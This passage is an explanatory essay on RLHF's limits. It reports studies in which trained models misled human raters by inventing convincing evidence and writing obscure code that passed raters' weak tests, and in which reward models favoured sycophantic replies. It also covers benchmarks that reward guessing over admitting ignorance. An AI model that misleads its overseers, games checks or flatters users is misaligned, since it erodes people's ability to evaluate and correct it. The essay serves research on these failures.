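*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. It used two tasks with known right answers, so people's judgements could be checked. In the first, a model with 7 billion weights read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote a program, and raters with Python experience had ten minutes to test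 it.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

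| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but raters approved their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance. They were not making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

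On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, their code became harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the models from before and after RLHF both wrote wrong programs. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later model's passed 26.8%, but only the later model's program passed all of the rater's tests.

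These were small models, and raters with more time or expertise might have caught more. But Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

One remedy is to give raters AI help. A model can criticise an answer, write test cases, break a task into smaller parts or argue against another model. There is some reason to expect this to work. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that after giving a wrong answer, ChatGPT often made further false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own. However, Wen and colleagues note that most work on AI assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's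 internal activity, which was almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model but no better than chance on the model they were studying.

AI judges can also replace human raters, but they may have the same weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, whereas an ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model did better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it judged.

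When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But the correctness check has to be thorough, because the models that learned to mislead people on programming tasks were also trained with an automatic check, one that ran only two easy tests.

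### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Language models tend to invent facts even before they are trained on human feedback. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that text prediction produces this tendency even when the training text contains no errors. They prove that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. A model can learn to recognise spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

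Supervised fine-tuning can make this worse, which is the third reason OpenAI gave at launch. According to John Schulman, as reported by The Decoder, if a trainer writes a correct answer containing an obscure fact the model never learned, the example can't teach the model to rely on what it has learned. Instead, the model learns to produce specific-sounding answers whether or not it has learned the facts. Wrong example answers can also teach a model to withhold facts it has learned. Trainers can't easily avoid either problem, since they usually don't know which facts the model has learned.

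Later training reduces some errors, including popular misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing, even when a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

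Their argument is about developers' tests, but raters can create the same incentive. A rater who can't check a date may well prefer a precise answer to an admission of ignorance. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that rewarding uncertainty indiscriminately doesn't solve this.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is then

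p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect to gain 0.5 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect to lose 1 point and should say "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of what a model gains by abstaining. It compares two reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

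| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model was only two points less accurate and made about a third as many errors. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank o4-mini higher. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain. But it suggests that the trade-off OpenAI described in 2022, between inventing answers and declining questions the model could answer, need not be severe. Abstaining has not eliminated wrong answers, and OpenAI still warns users that ChatGPT may express high confidence in them.

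### Faults that better engineering can fix

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which developers could address by improving the method, and fundamental ones, which require methods other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not strict.

They class careless, biased and unrepresentative raters as tractable problems. Raters often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them a reason to rush, and some hand the work to a chatbot. A developer can pay them differently, check their work or hire a wider range of people. By the same standard, over-optimisation and excessive length look tractable, because people can recognise the bad answers and their corrections can improve the reward model. Excessive length is still not solved, though, since length controls have had mixed results.

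Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people can't reliably judge difficult work and that a model can mislead them. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all miss the same error. Wen and colleagues' results support this, at least for raters working without help. Sycophancy is only partly a fundamental problem. Developers can reduce flattery with better data and tests, but when a false belief is hard to refute, raters may sincerely prefer the answer that confirms it.

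Checkable rewards avoid the problem of misled raters by removing human judgement from the reward, so by this definition they replace RLHF rather than repair it. They work for maths and code but not for most personal advice, which has no answer that a program could check. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Casper and colleagues list the cost of good feedback as another fundamental limit. Conversations about personal advice can be long, and a fixed budget pays for fewer judgements when raters have to read long conversations, so RLHF tends to work less well on them.
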